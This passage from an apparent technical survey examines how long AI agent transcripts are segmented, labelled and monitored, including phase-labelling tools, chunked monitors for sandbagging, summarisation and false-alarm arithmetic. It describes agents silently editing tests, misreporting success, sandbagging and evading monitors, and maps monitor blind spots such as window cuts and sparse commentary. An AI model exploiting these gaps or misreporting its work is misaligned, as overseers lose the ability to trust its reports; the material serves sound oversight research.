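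Each sensor has its own limits. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains that a wrist sensor measures the total force but doesn't show which finger is touching something. In a failure described in *RT²C* (2026), a robot pressed a latch with the middle of its finger. Its touch sensors were in the fingertips, so it had no tactile signal showing whether the latch had closed.

Sensors can also detect events that fall between sampled frames. *PDRVLA* (2026) describes a collection of 20,101 hours of robot video with subtask labels. Where the source had no labels, a model produced them from a sample of 4.4% of the frames, and the researchers extended each label to the frames in between. At one frame a second, a slip lasting a fifth of a second has a 20% chance of appearing in a sampled frame. Touch sensors can take hundreds of readings a second, so a review tool could select extra frames around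 any sudden change in force. This would not help with brief events that involve no contact, such as a person stepping into the robot's path and out again.

### What more sensors leave out

Other sensors can recover only some of what happens outside the camera's view. A force sensor would register the arm bumping into a shelf behind it, but not a cup falling from that shelf a moment later. Another camera would help if it covered the shelf. Segmentation software can also hide gaps in the footage. When the hands briefly leave the picture, Gupta and colleagues' system continues the previous action's label, and it can go back and fill in short interruptions. This produces cleaner labels, but a reviewer would see one unbroken action that included moments when the hands were out of view. A review tool should mark those moments as unseen.

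If a robot picks up the wrong cup and it looks like the right one, force and touch sensors usually won't reveal the mistake. The robot reaches, grasps, carries and releases as it should, and the segment boundaries are all correct. The sensors might detect a difference in weight, but two cups of the same model would weigh the same. The overseer needs the instruction and a way to identify the object, such as a barcode or a record of where each cup started.

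Slow deterioration is harder still, because a method that compares each moment with the recent past adapts to it. Suppose every number in Gorlo and colleagues' embedding drifts at a steady rate as a gripper wears out. The newest value then differs from the mean of the previous 64 by 32.5 frames' worth of drift, and the standard deviation of those 64 is about 18.5 frames' worth. The surprise is 32.5 ÷ 18.5, or about 1.8, however fast the drift is. Because the surprise stays constant, it never forms a peak, and the program never places a boundary.

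A force sensor may record the wear, but someone has to compare its readings over a period much longer than one run. Changes in the sensors can also distort the comparison. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* found that the baseline of low-cost touch pads varied after replacement. Event-aligned segments would help because an overseer could compare the grip force in every grasp of the same kind of cup since the last service.

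## How well do language models divide a transcript into phases?

A language model can read both what an agent changed and what the agent wrote about the change, but the analyst has to decide whether to supply the phase labels or let the model create them. With a closed vocabulary, the analyst writes a list of phases and the model assigns each part of the transcript to one of them. This makes runs easy to compare, but the list has no label for kinds of work the analyst left out. With an open vocabulary, or free naming, the model makes up a name for each segment. It can then label unexpected work, but it may give the same work several different names.

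### Labels from a fixed list

Transect, the tool that Pilditch and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute released in October 2026, uses a closed vocabulary of phases. The analyst first writes a specification, or "Spec", for a family of evaluations, such as AI research tasks or attacks on a practice network. The Spec describes the task and defines each phase. Every run in the family gets the same Spec, so "debugging" has the same definition in all of them.

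Transect's built-in phase scanner then labels a run as follows:

1. It shortens each of the main agent's outputs to a digest, which contains the names of any tools used, up to 300 characters of the agent's message and up to 300 characters of its reasoning, if the log includes it.
2. It gives the digests to a language model, called the judge, in batches of 40, along with the label of the phase before the batch.
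3. The judge proposes where each phase starts and ends, and gives it a label from the Spec or "none of the above".
4. The scanner joins the batches and merges neighbouring phases that have the same label.

The digest includes the name of a tool but not what the agent did with it. In the login run, steps 5 and 9 would both appear as file edits, and the judge could tell them apart only by the agent's comments. If the agent described step 9 as "correcting an outdated test", the judge could not check whether that was true.

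The analyst can have one model judge the run once or several times, or use several different models. With more than one judgement, the scanner takes a vote on each output before it builds the phases. A second model call, the verifier, can then review doubtful phases, such as those with low confidence or low agreement, and a random sample of the rest.

The verifier also reviews any phase of one or two outputs that sits between two phases with the same label. For example, if the judge labels steps 7–8 "testing", step 9 "debugging" and step 10 "testing", step 9 goes to the verifier along with the labels on either side. If the verifier chooses "testing" with a stated confidence of at least 0.6, step 9 is relabeled and steps 7–10 merge into one phase. This is a reasonable way to remove stray labels, but it can also hide a brief action that an overseer needs to see. Transect keeps a record of these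 reviews, and an overseer might learn more from the list of overturned labels than from the finished phases.

### Labels on steps that no model judged

Transect's report shows the phases as a continuous band along a timeline, although a model may not have judged every output in it. Sometimes the judge receives an output's digest but leaves it out of the phases it returns, and the scanner fills the gap with an earlier label. Other outputs never reach the judge because they have no text to shorten, so the scanner labels them by their position on the timeline.

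Suppose the agent in the login run comments each time it runs the tests but changes the expected result in step 9 without writing anything. Step 9 would have no digest, and if the phase around it was "testing", it would be labelled "testing" too, although no model had considered it. This wouldn't show up in the agreement figures, which count only labels that a judge gave.

Transect's tables record how each output got its label, so a careful reviewer can find the unjudged ones. Leaving their labels blank in the main display would be safer, especially because an agent with something to hide has a reason to write less about it.

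### Five readings of a research run

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated Transect on the 13-million-token research run, using custom scanners in place of the built-in one. Claude Opus 4.7 read each of the main agent's 580 outputs in full, including the agent's inputs to tools, with up to three outputs before and after for context. It labelled every output five times from a list of ten general research activities and five times from a list written for this task. The most frequent label from each list was used. After merging, the task-specific labels formed 129 phases, averaging four or five outputs each.

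All five readings agreed on 81.7% of outputs for the general activities and 82.1% for the task-specific ones. The general labels included "Reflecting" for 56 outputs, "Evidence interpretation" for 27 and "Hypothesising" for only two. "Analysis design" never appeared. Both "Hypothesising" outputs came when the agent was planning theoretical work on a method it had already proposed, and it handed that work to a sub-agent.

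This result is useful because a reviewer reading 580 outputs in order would struggle to notice that something was missing. The obvious interpretation is that the agent did little to generate new ideas. The token count is consistent with this, since about 22,000 of the 14.5 million tokens went to "PFN solution ideation" (a PFN is the type of model the agent was studying). But the task-specific labels behind that count came from the same judge, so it isn't independent evidence.

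Pilditch and colleagues suggest another explanation. The scanner gave each output one principal label, so it may have missed hypotheses that the agent formed while mainly doing something else. They treat a missing label as only weak evidence that the behaviour did not occur.

### Why agreement doesn't show that a label is right

Judging a run five times with one model measures only **repeatability**, which is whether the same procedure gives the same label again. It doesn't measure **validity**, which is whether the label correctly describes what the agent did. If the model treats every test edit as routine testing, it will label step 9 "testing" all five times, and the unanimous vote will look like strong evidence that the label is correct.

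Using several models would expose some errors of this kind, but the models would still share the same definitions and excerpts. In the research run, the agent under review was also Claude Opus 4.7, so it may have shared the judge's blind spots. Stability also varied between labels, which the overall figure of 82% doesn't show. "Reflecting" and "Evidence interpretation" were among the less stable labels, and they matter more than routine engineering when judging the agent's research.

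Transect can test whether the judge is responding to the names of the phases rather than their definitions. It replaces the names with neutral codes, keeps the definitions, and runs the analysis again. If many labels change, and more than change between ordinary repeats, the judge was probably responding to the names. Labels that stay the same could still be wrong, since the test checks for only one source of error.

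Checking validity requires an outside standard, such as labels from people who worked independently of the model. Pilditch and colleagues didn't collect such labels for the research run. In *Failure as a Process*, two people read each complete trajectory before finalizing the model's draft labels. This is much better than trusting the draft, though people who start from a draft may accept mistakes they wouldn't have made themselves.

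Two studies of the same vocabulary show how much agreement depends on the material. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced Act-ONOMY in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. It lists 10 actions, such as planning, evaluating and executing, which divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. The researchers tested it on 20 sentences from research papers that described what agents do. For the 10 actions, kappa was 0.87 between two people and 0.74 between a model and one of those people.

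Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, applied the same list to real trajectories, counting each agent output as one step. On a sample of 56 steps, a person and the model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with a kappa of only 0.30. The person marked memory use in 13 steps and the model in none. The person marked planning in 11 steps and the model in 22.

The two kappas aren't strictly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues used a different model, allowed several labels per step, and had only one person's labels for a small sample. Stronger models may also do better than GPT-OSS-120B. Still, a sentence that a researcher wrote to describe a behaviour is much easier to label than a raw log, so good agreement on such sentences is weak evidence that a model will label a transcript well.

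### What a fixed list can't name

If the list for the login run is "reading", "editing", "testing", "debugging" and "reporting", step 9 fits "editing" or "debugging" well enough that the judge has no reason to choose "none of the above". That option helps with unusual activities but does little to catch familiar ones done for an improper purpose.

A list also reflects what its writer wanted to know. SWE-agent is a coding agent whose developers sorted its frequent commands into reproducing a bug, finding the file, finding the line, editing and submitting. When Gao and colleagues applied Act-ONOMY to 100 of its runs, they also found planning, evaluation and reflection, which the developers' list did not include. But step 9 would probably count as "executing" under Act-ONOMY's top-level actions, and so would an honest edit.

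The task-specific list for the research run has a category called "Non-research-relevant engineering", which covers setting up machines, managing files and obtaining permissions. It accounts for about 2.2 million tokens, the third-largest share. The category suits people studying research skill, but a security reviewer would want to look at permission changes first, and the label could lead them to skip those changes.

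Act-ONOMY offers a compromise between closed and open vocabularies. If no sub-action or finer category fits, the labelling tool can propose a new one, and people can review it before adding it to the shared list. The 10 main actions stay mostly fixed, so runs remain comparable at that level. Extending the list still depends on the model detecting that the existing labels don't fit.

### What one label per step hides

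Most steps contain more than one kind of activity. Zhao and colleagues had their model mark up to three short passages in each step and label each one. It marked an average of 1.97 passages per step over 947,383 steps, while the person who checked the sample marked 2.34. Keeping only one label per step would therefore discard about half of what the model marked, though two passages in a step sometimes share a label.

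In step 9, the agent might write, "The expected result looks out of date, so I'll update it and run the test again", and then edit the file. It has judged the test, decided to change it, changed it and said what it will do next. Suppose five readings give three votes for "testing" and two for "debugging". The label is then "testing", and steps 7–10 become a single phase. The verifier only reviews phases with agreement below 60%, so it doesn't review this one, which has exactly 60%.

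A reviewer's one remaining clue would be a strip in the research run's charts that shows how many pairs of readings disagree on each output. With a vote of three to two, six of the ten pairs disagree, so step 9 would appear as a dark mark within a phase with little other disagreement. If all five readings chose "testing", there would be no mark, even if every reading had detected the edit and treated it as secondary.

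A better solution is to ask about the edit separately. Transect allows custom scanners, so an analyst could have a model answer another question about every output, such as "Did the agent change how its own work will be checked?" Step 9 could then keep its "testing" label in the outline and also have a flag. The analyst would have to think of the question first, but wouldn't need to fit every concern into one list of phases.

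A segment's label can be correct and still leave out a fault. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of agents in which a planner sets subgoals and an actor carries them out, so each subgoal defines a segment. Among the runs in which a model judged that the actor had pursued every subgoal it was given, 82.9% contained at least one moment when the planner and the actor disagreed about the state of the environment. In one example, the actor misreads a box's position as one column too far to the right and pushes the box to a place from which the puzzle can't be solved. A label such as "move the upper box" would be accurate for that segment, but a reviewer wouldn't learn of the misreading from it.

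### Naming the work as it changes

Free naming avoids the need to list every activity in advance. *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, September 2026) uses it to find out what agents spend their time and tokens on. In ordinary software, a profiler adds up the time spent in each function, which works because a function has the same name every time it runs. An agent's log has no comparable names for activities. In three failed attempts at one deployment task, 102 of the 105 authentication operations appeared in the log only as "run", a category that also included 97 unrelated operations.

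AgentPProf creates the missing names by dividing the trajectory repeatedly:

1. A model reads the trajectory and marks each point where the agent's responsibility changes, meaning the piece of work it is trying to get done.
2. It names each resulting segment in one to three words, starting with a verb.
3. It looks for further changes inside each segment and names those parts too.
4. It stops dividing a segment that reads as one coherent piece of work.

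The model can revise its marks until it considers the division complete. For the login run, the result might look like this.

| Steps | First level | Second level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | repair login | inspect code |
| 4–6 | repair login | edit code |
| 7–8 | verify repair | run tests |
| 9 | verify repair | update test |
| 10 | verify repair | run tests |
| 11–12 | report result | – |

The two levels suit different readers. The first gives a short outline, and the second keeps the test change visible even though nobody listed test changes as something to look for. But the model might equally group steps 7–10 as one coherent piece of checking and not divide them further. It is told to mark changes of responsibility, and an agent can do something improper without changing what it is responsible for.

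In the deployment runs, the language model chose its own segment names and called one segment "diagnose authentication". It took up 21% of the operations and 46% of the tokens. In it, the agents kept trying different connections without fixing the faulty credentials. An analyst who listed the phases beforehand might well have put all of this under "debugging".

When a model chooses its own names for phases, the names have to be made consistent before anyone can add up the work across runs. In the main test of AgentPProf, the model produced 3,895 different names, which a further step reduced to 783. Some merges would do little harm, such as "fix authentication" with "diagnose authentication", but merging "update test" with "fix test" could put a legitimate repair and a tampered test under the same name. An overseer should therefore be able to see the original names.

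### How closely free segments match human ones

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 405 trajectories from CodeTraceBench, a collection of coding runs in which people had marked 2,948 stages. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model GPT-5.6-sol, and hid the human-marked stages until it had finished. They scored the results with the two measures from the earlier twelve-step examples, requiring an exact match for boundary F1.

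| Method | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall | B-cubed F1 | Boundary F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 0.793 | 0.736 | 0.764 | 0.480 |
| Statistical method based on recurring patterns | 0.782 | 0.575 | 0.663 | 0.266 |
| Small language model, one turn at a time | 0.557 | 0.792 | 0.650 | 0.257 |
| Every recorded step separate | 0.983 | 0.221 | 0.361 | 0.246 |

Codex does clearly better than the statistical method, almost entirely because its recall is higher. The two methods mix steps from different human stages about equally often, but Codex splits fewer of the stages. The small language model instead often merges separate stages.

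The boundary score is less impressive. Codex marked 4,496 boundaries, about 11 per trajectory, while people marked about seven stages per trajectory. These totals roughly imply that Codex found a little over 60% of the human boundaries, and that about 40% of its own boundaries matched a human one. Some of the others may be only a step away from a human boundary, but exact scoring counts them as wrong.

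Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to over-segmentation, which is easier to repair than under-segmentation. But Codex also merges steps that people put in separate stages. Its B-cubed precision of 0.793 means that, for an average step, about a fifth of the steps in its segment belong to a different stage in the human labels.

These trajectories average about 42 steps. Zheng and colleagues also ran AgentPProf on much longer sessions from one developer's computer, some lasting tens of hours, but they report no comparison with human stages for those sessions. The method takes little enough time and compute to try on long runs. Codex divided all 405 trajectories in 37 minutes, reading about 30,000 tokens for each. It is still unknown whether the method stays as accurate over hundreds of steps.

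### When people have marked a different unit

Given the same instruction, Codex achieved a B-cubed F1 of only 0.448 on OSWorld-Human, a set of tasks in desktop applications. A simple classifier trained on examples of the human groups reached 0.816, and a statistical method with no language model reached 0.786.

The main reason is probably the kind of unit. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) wanted to make computer-using agents faster, so in *OSWorld-Human* they grouped actions that an agent could carry out correctly from a single screenshot, without stopping to plan between them. Clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column form one group if everything needed is already on the screen. A group ends when the agent needs a new view of the screen, even if its purpose hasn't changed. Spreadsheet tasks average 13.2 actions in 4.5 groups.

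A model that divides by purpose could reasonably leave such a task whole. Suppose a task has nine actions in three groups of three, and the model puts all nine in one segment. Its B-cubed recall is 1, its precision is ⅓ and its F1 is 0.5, close to what Codex scored. Zheng and colleagues report that Codex placed coarser, task-level boundaries. The result shows that a general instruction won't always produce the unit an overseer wants, but it doesn't show that Codex misunderstood the tasks.

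The instruction can specify the size of the segments more directly. *HISR* (2026), a method for training agents on household tasks, uses a language model to divide trajectories by stage or subgoal. Its prompt includes an instruction to prefer many short segments and a warning that too few may mean the division is too coarse. A prompt for a five-line summary would produce a very different division of the same run. A team should therefore decide what the segments are for, state that purpose in the instruction, and test the result on runs that its own reviewers have divided for the same purpose.

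### Do the names help a reader find faults?

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the divisions help a reader find faults, using 220 failed runs from TraceElephant, a benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems. The language model Grok 4.5 ranked the operations in each run by how likely they were to be faulty. If a run has one faulty operation, ranking it first scores 1, second ½ and third ⅓.

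| What the model read | Average score | Share of the text opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole run | 0.502 | 100% |
| Up to five groups, chosen by AgentPProf's names | 0.455 | 53% |
| Up to five groups, chosen by the type of action | 0.465 | 65% |

The model produced its best ranking when it read everything. With AgentPProf's names, it opened less text than with action types and was about as accurate, but both methods missed something that the full reading caught. Cutting the reading by 47% is also a modest gain for an overseer with thousands of pages to read.

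Grouping helped more when it was added to a full reading. On three benchmarks, existing judges read each run and rated its operations, often giving several the same rating. Breaking these ties with AgentPProf's groups raised the average score by 0.031 to 0.117. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the way the groups keep related evidence together rather than to the groups' names.

Segments named "recover interaction", in which the agent retried a search or went back to an earlier page, took up 44.6% of the steps in 238 failed runs by web agents and 12.0% in 202 successful ones. This share also helped identify the runs that experts had independently labelled as stuck in loops, with an average precision of 0.634 against 0.398 for chance, which is evidence that the names describe what happened. However, a simple check for repeated actions and errors did just as well, at 0.656, although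 it couldn't show what the agents were retrying.

All of these readers were language models, and Pilditch and colleagues haven't measured whether Transect's reports save human reviewers time or help them miss less. The runs in the reading test were short, at about 12,600 tokens each, so a model could read them whole. With the 13-million-token research run, a reviewer will have to rely on names or phases to choose what to open, and the loss in accuracy could be larger or smaller than in this test.

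## How much of a run should a monitor see at once?

A monitor can read a short run whole, but the 13-million-token research run would not fit even into a model that accepts a million tokens at a time. For long runs, the overseer has to choose the monitor's view, and there are four common choices:

- the whole transcript, with one verdict for the run
- fixed windows, which are consecutive stretches of equal length that the monitor judges separately
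- overlapping windows, each of which repeats the end of the one before
- summaries, where a model summarises each segment and a monitor then judges the summaries together.

The simplest approach is to have the monitor read the whole transcript. The monitor in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) looks for agents that secretly work against their users. It reads the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and their outputs, and gives the run a single suspicion score from 1 to 10. This takes little compute when runs are short. In one of the paper's three collections of runs, the median run has 12 turns and about 4,500 tokens.

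### Why a wider view can lower accuracy

A perfect monitor would never do worse with a wider view, because it could ignore whatever it didn't need. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the upper limit for any monitor that reads one record:

best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad runs the monitor flags and the share of harmless runs it passes. Total variation distance (TV) measures how different bad and harmless runs look in the monitor's view. It is 0 if they look the same and 1 if they never look alike.

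Suppose agents that tamper with a test always do so after a failure. Suppose 30% of honest agents edit a test at some point, but only 10% do so after a failure. If the monitor sees only whether the agent edited a test, TV is 0.7 and the best possible accuracy is 85%. If it also sees the test results from before the edit, TV is 0.9 and the best possible accuracy is 95%.

Language models can perform far below the limit. Xu tested nine of them on sessions in which an assistant might reveal another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak, but the models' balanced accuracy averaged 60.9%, where 50% is chance. In a related comparison, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The strongest models tested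 were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may do better.

Language models can do worse when they read very long texts, according to findings cited in *Traj-CoA* (2025), which uses such models to predict patients' risk of lung cancer from their medical records. Showing a monitor less of a run at once could therefore help, as long as that part includes the evidence it needs.

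### Twenty messages at a time

Participants in a 30-hour AI safety project tried giving monitors narrower views of transcripts from MALT, METR's collection of long agent transcripts with labelled behaviours. They used 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens. Of these, 293 were harmless and 260 contained some form of sandbagging, which usually means deliberately performing below one's ability.

The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI. It scored each transcript for deception from 0 to 100, first as a whole and then in chunks of 20 consecutive messages. A message was a user or agent turn, a system instruction or a tool result. The highest chunk score became the transcript's score, and the threshold for flagging it was 50.

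| Behaviour | What chunking added |
| --- | --- |
| Solving only part of the problem | Caught about 93% of the cases that whole-transcript reading missed |
| Imitating a weaker model | Caught about 86% of them |
| Refusing | Caught about 45% of them |
| Sabotaging the task | Small gain |
| Reasoning about unnecessary aspects of the task | None: both methods missed all 53 cases |
| Giving up with resources left | None: both methods missed all 17 cases |

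Whole-transcript reading did better on only one transcript, and the chunked monitor raised no false alarms on the harmless ones.

The gain is surprising because GPT-4.1 mini accepts a million tokens and, in OpenAI's own tests, had found planted facts anywhere in a text of that length. Finding a stated fact is probably easier than judging whether an agent is holding back, though. The participants suggest that the signs of sandbagging were concentrated in a few turns and that thousands of other tokens diluted them when the model read everything, but they didn't measure this. Length can't be the whole explanation, since both methods caught more refusals in longer transcripts than in shorter ones.

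The experiment covered one small monitor, one chunk size and one threshold. A stronger model might benefit less from chunking, and a lower threshold might have brought the whole-transcript monitor's results closer to the chunked monitor's. The behaviour was also mostly artificial, because the agents were instructed to misbehave in every sandbagging category except giving up, where chunking caught nothing. The largest gain came in a category that was meant to be benign, in which the agent left part of a problem unsolved to help the user learn. These results are a good reason to test smaller views, but they are weak evidence of how much real misbehaviour smaller views would catch.

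### Where the windows end

A fixed window can separate closely related messages. If the login run starts with the developer's request and each step adds two messages (a tool call and its result), the run has 25 messages. The first 20-message chunk ends with the command in step 10 that reruns the tests, and the second begins with the result. A monitor reading only the first chunk would see the failed test and the changed expectation but not the pass that followed, while one reading only the second would see just a passing test and a report.

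*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) warns that separating an action from its result can lead a model to invent details or mark the agent down unfairly. The paper's analysis tool cuts at a safe place, or at a maximum length if it doesn't reach one in time. It carries a sliding memory from one batch to the next and combines the separate assessments at the end. In the login run, moving the cut by one message would keep the test command and its result together.

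Overlapping windows can be used without finding a safe place to split the run. *KLong* (2026) uses them to train agents on runs that are too long to fit in the model's context, and it repeats the task description at the start of every window. A monitor needs that description too, for example to judge whether the developer's request allowed the agent to edit the tests.

Overlap increases the number of windows a monitor has to read. A 500-step run needs 25 windows of 20 steps without overlap, and 49 if each window shares ten steps with the one before. With that overlap, any 11 consecutive steps will appear together in at least one window, so steps 7–10 of the login run could never end up separated. Two related steps 200 steps apart will still never appear together.

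The best window size is hard to know without testing. *Traj-CoA* tested different chunk sizes on medical records, which a chain of language models read one chunk at a time. With the total fixed at 80,000 tokens, chunks of 8,000 gave better predictions than chunks of 2,000 or 16,000. According to the paper, small chunks make a long chain of summaries in which early details get lost, while large chunks make fine details easy to miss. The first problem wouldn't affect a monitor that scores each window independently, because it doesn't pass summaries along a chain. But small windows would still be a problem for that monitor because it would have to give more verdicts.

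### Fifty chances to be wrong

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its errors on different segments are independent. If a harmless run has 50 segments, the monitor passes all of them with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so it wrongly flags about 39% of such runs.

| Segments in the run | Harmless runs flagged, at 1% per segment | At 0.1% per segment |
| --- | --- | --- |
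| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

To raise false alarms on only 1% of 50-segment runs, a monitor could wrongly flag only about one segment in 5,000. A test on a few hundred harmless segments can't show whether a monitor is that accurate.

Splitting a run into segments can also make the monitor's unusable answers matter more. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* assigns a default score of 5 out of 10 when its monitor refuses to answer or gives no valid score. This does little harm when a run has one score. But if the run's score is the highest of 50 segment scores, one unusable answer guarantees it at least a 5.

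The chunked monitor on MALT avoided this problem in testing, wrongly flagging none of the 293 harmless transcripts. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would have only about a 5% chance of that result. But harmless transcripts in a research collection may be easier to recognise as harmless than everyday work, and everyday runs can be much longer.

### Thresholds and averages

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold, but that also makes the monitor miss real faults. Suppose scores for harmless segments follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One type of bad run has 49 harmless segments and one bad segment, which scores 3 points higher on average. In another type, a weak fault raises the score of each of the 50 segments by half a point. The table compares three rules for deciding when to flag a run.

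| Rule for flagging a run | Harmless runs flagged | Runs with one bad segment flagged | Runs with a weak fault throughout flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score is above 2.33 | 39% | 85% | 82% |
| Highest score is above 3.54 | 1% | 30% | 6% |
| Average score is above 0.33 | 1% | 3% | 89% |

The higher threshold cuts false alarms from 39% to 1%, but the monitor then misses 70% of the runs with one bad segment. Averaging the segment scores works very well for a weak, persistent fault but is nearly useless for a single bad segment, because the 49 ordinary scores outweigh it. Changing a test or deleting a repository usually takes up only one segment, so an overseer worried about such actions shouldn't average.

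False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Around 2% contained a severe case of evading a monitor, and around 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. If 2% of 10,000 runs have one bad segment, the first rule in the table catches about 170 of the 200 bad runs but raises about 3,900 false alarms, so only about one flagged run in 24 has a fault. The second rule catches about 60 bad runs and raises only about 100 false alarms, so more than a third of its flags are correct.

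### When errors come together

A monitor's errors are seldom independent. If a project runs its tests in an unusual way, a monitor that misreads this in one segment will probably misread it in the next. Suppose one harmless run in ten has a feature like this, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of the segments in those runs and none in other harmless runs. The average false positive rate is still 1% per segment, but with 50 segments per run, the monitor flags about 10% of harmless runs instead of the 39% it would flag if its errors were independent.

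So a calculation that assumes errors are independent can greatly overstate the number of false alarms. But clustered errors keep falling on the same projects, and reviewers may start to dismiss every flag from those projects.

Missed faults can cluster too. If a monitor passes a faulty step in one window because the agent commented that a test was "out of date", it will probably pass the step again in an overlapping window that includes the same comment. Reading the step twice adds much less protection than two independent readings would. A team can measure the effect of clustering on false alarms by running its monitor on complete harmless runs and counting how many it flags, rather than testing it on separate segments and multiplying the rates.

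### Summaries of summaries

Scores from separate segments are also hard to interpret together. Fifty low scores look the same whether an agent clicked a button for fifty unrelated reasons or was running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. Summaries of the segments record some of what happened, so a model can look for a pattern across them.

Anthropic used this approach when it released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published in February 2025, describe two stages:

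1. A model reads one interaction, meaning everything Claude received in a request and everything it wrote in response. This can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The model condenses it to a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern of use. It cites typical interactions so that a person can check its conclusions against the originals.

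The models' instructions also define levels of harm with examples, and each summary includes a harm rating that determines whether the case goes to a human reviewer. The models are also instructed to flag obviously harmful use that isn't on the list. This worked at least once, when the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Anthropic's staff compared first-stage summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These figures include summaries rated "Mostly" on a four-point scale, which allowed minor flaws, and cover a mixture of ordinary use and deliberate tests. A summary of harmless use has little important to leave out, so completeness could be lower for harmful interactions. Even at 98%, a user with 100 interactions would have an 87% chance of at least one summary that was not complete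 enough, if the failures were independent.

Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the second stage is harder to check because its conclusions are more abstract. Reviewers first read the report on a user. If they agreed that it indicated a possible violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. They found the reports highly reliable, but this procedure is much better at catching a false accusation than a missed harm, because a reviewer would usually have no reason to open the original interactions if the report left out a problem.

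Anthropic designed these summaries to catch users who misuse Claude, and catching an agent that misleads its user requires different details. A summary of the login run's intent and outcome could easily leave out step 9, and a second stage that reads only summaries can't recover it. Asking the summarizer to list every change to a test, permission or log separately would help.

A summariser can also repeat an agent's own misleading account. In one session Zhang studied, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that the integration tests had been converted. A summary based on that final message would have repeated the false claim. Links to the original steps let a reader check a summary's claims, but they don't help the reader find what the summary leaves out.

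### Combining narrow and wide views

An overseer can also use more than one view. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) described a monitor that reviewed OpenAI's agents after each session ended. It read their tool use and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four layers before the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

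Activation probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI's probes check every token the model generates, a far smaller unit than a tool call, and pass worrying signals on for closer investigation. Even one false alarm per 100,000 tokens would mean about 130 false alarms in a run of 13 million tokens, so a second monitor that sees more of the run needs to check what the probes flag.

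A second reader could help in the 50-segment example. Suppose the first monitor uses the low threshold, so it flags 39% of harmless runs and 85% of runs with one bad segment. A stronger model then reads each flagged run in full, confirming 90% of the bad ones and wrongly confirming 5% of the harmless ones. If the two stages make independent errors, together they flag about 2% of harmless runs and catch 76% of the bad ones. Using the first monitor alone with a higher threshold caught only 30% of the bad runs, though with half as many false alarms.

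The second model must read more than a third of all runs, which may be too expensive. It also never sees the runs that the first monitor passes, including those where harm is spread so thinly that no single segment looks suspicious. A team could estimate how much harm is missed this way by also sending the second model a random sample of unflagged runs.

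## Which harms disappear when a run is judged in pieces?

A monitor can judge every segment of a run correctly and still miss that the run as a whole did harm. Suppose a company gives an agent a $1,000 budget for a job, and a monitor checks that the agent spends no more than $150 in any of ten segments. If the agent spends $120 in each, every segment passes, but the agent has spent $1,200 in total.

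Lowering the limit to $100 would guarantee that any run passing all ten checks stays within the budget, but it would also flag an agent that bought only one $400 software licence. A running total would catch overspending without flagging that purchase. In this run, it would pass the $1,000 budget in the ninth segment. This works only because spending adds up and someone set the budget in advance, whereas most harms have no amounts to add.

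Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, make the same point about actions. Every action can pass a safety check in its immediate context even though the run as a whole breaks a safety rule. In their example, an agent is asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. It reads customer records, saves them to a working file, and emails the summary through an outside service. These steps are all ordinary parts of the job, but the emailed summary still contains the raw customer data.

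### Four blind spots

Harms that segment-by-segment review tends to miss fall into four groups.

| Blind spot | What separate pieces show | What the reviewer also needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause and effect on opposite sides of a boundary | A small omission, then later an ordinary-looking action | Both segments together |
| Slow drift | Little change from one segment to the next | The original instructions, and the state of the work |
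| Harm assembled from innocuous parts | Several reasonable actions | What the actions add up to |
| Activity spread over sessions or accounts | Several ordinary runs | A link between the runs |

A single run can involve harms from more than one of these groups, but it's still worth separating them because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a reviewer who rereads a complete run can connect a mistake with its consequences, but can't tell from that run that three other accounts were working towards the same end.

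### A mistake in one segment and its damage in another

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies harm that agents do by accident. Its 596 runs average 24 steps, and nobody in them is trying to trick the agent. In one illustration, an agent rescheduling a meeting doesn't confirm the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong contact. If the run is split between the skipped confirmation and the sending, one reviewer sees only the missing confirmation, which is often harmless, and the other sees only that the agent sent notes to a contact.

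The best language model scored 80 out of 100 at telling safe runs from unsafe ones when it read each run whole, while trained people scored 91. This score is the average of the F1 for safe runs and the F1 for unsafe runs. Finding the risky steps was much harder. Even when answers up to three steps off counted as correct, the best models scored about 60 and people about 90.

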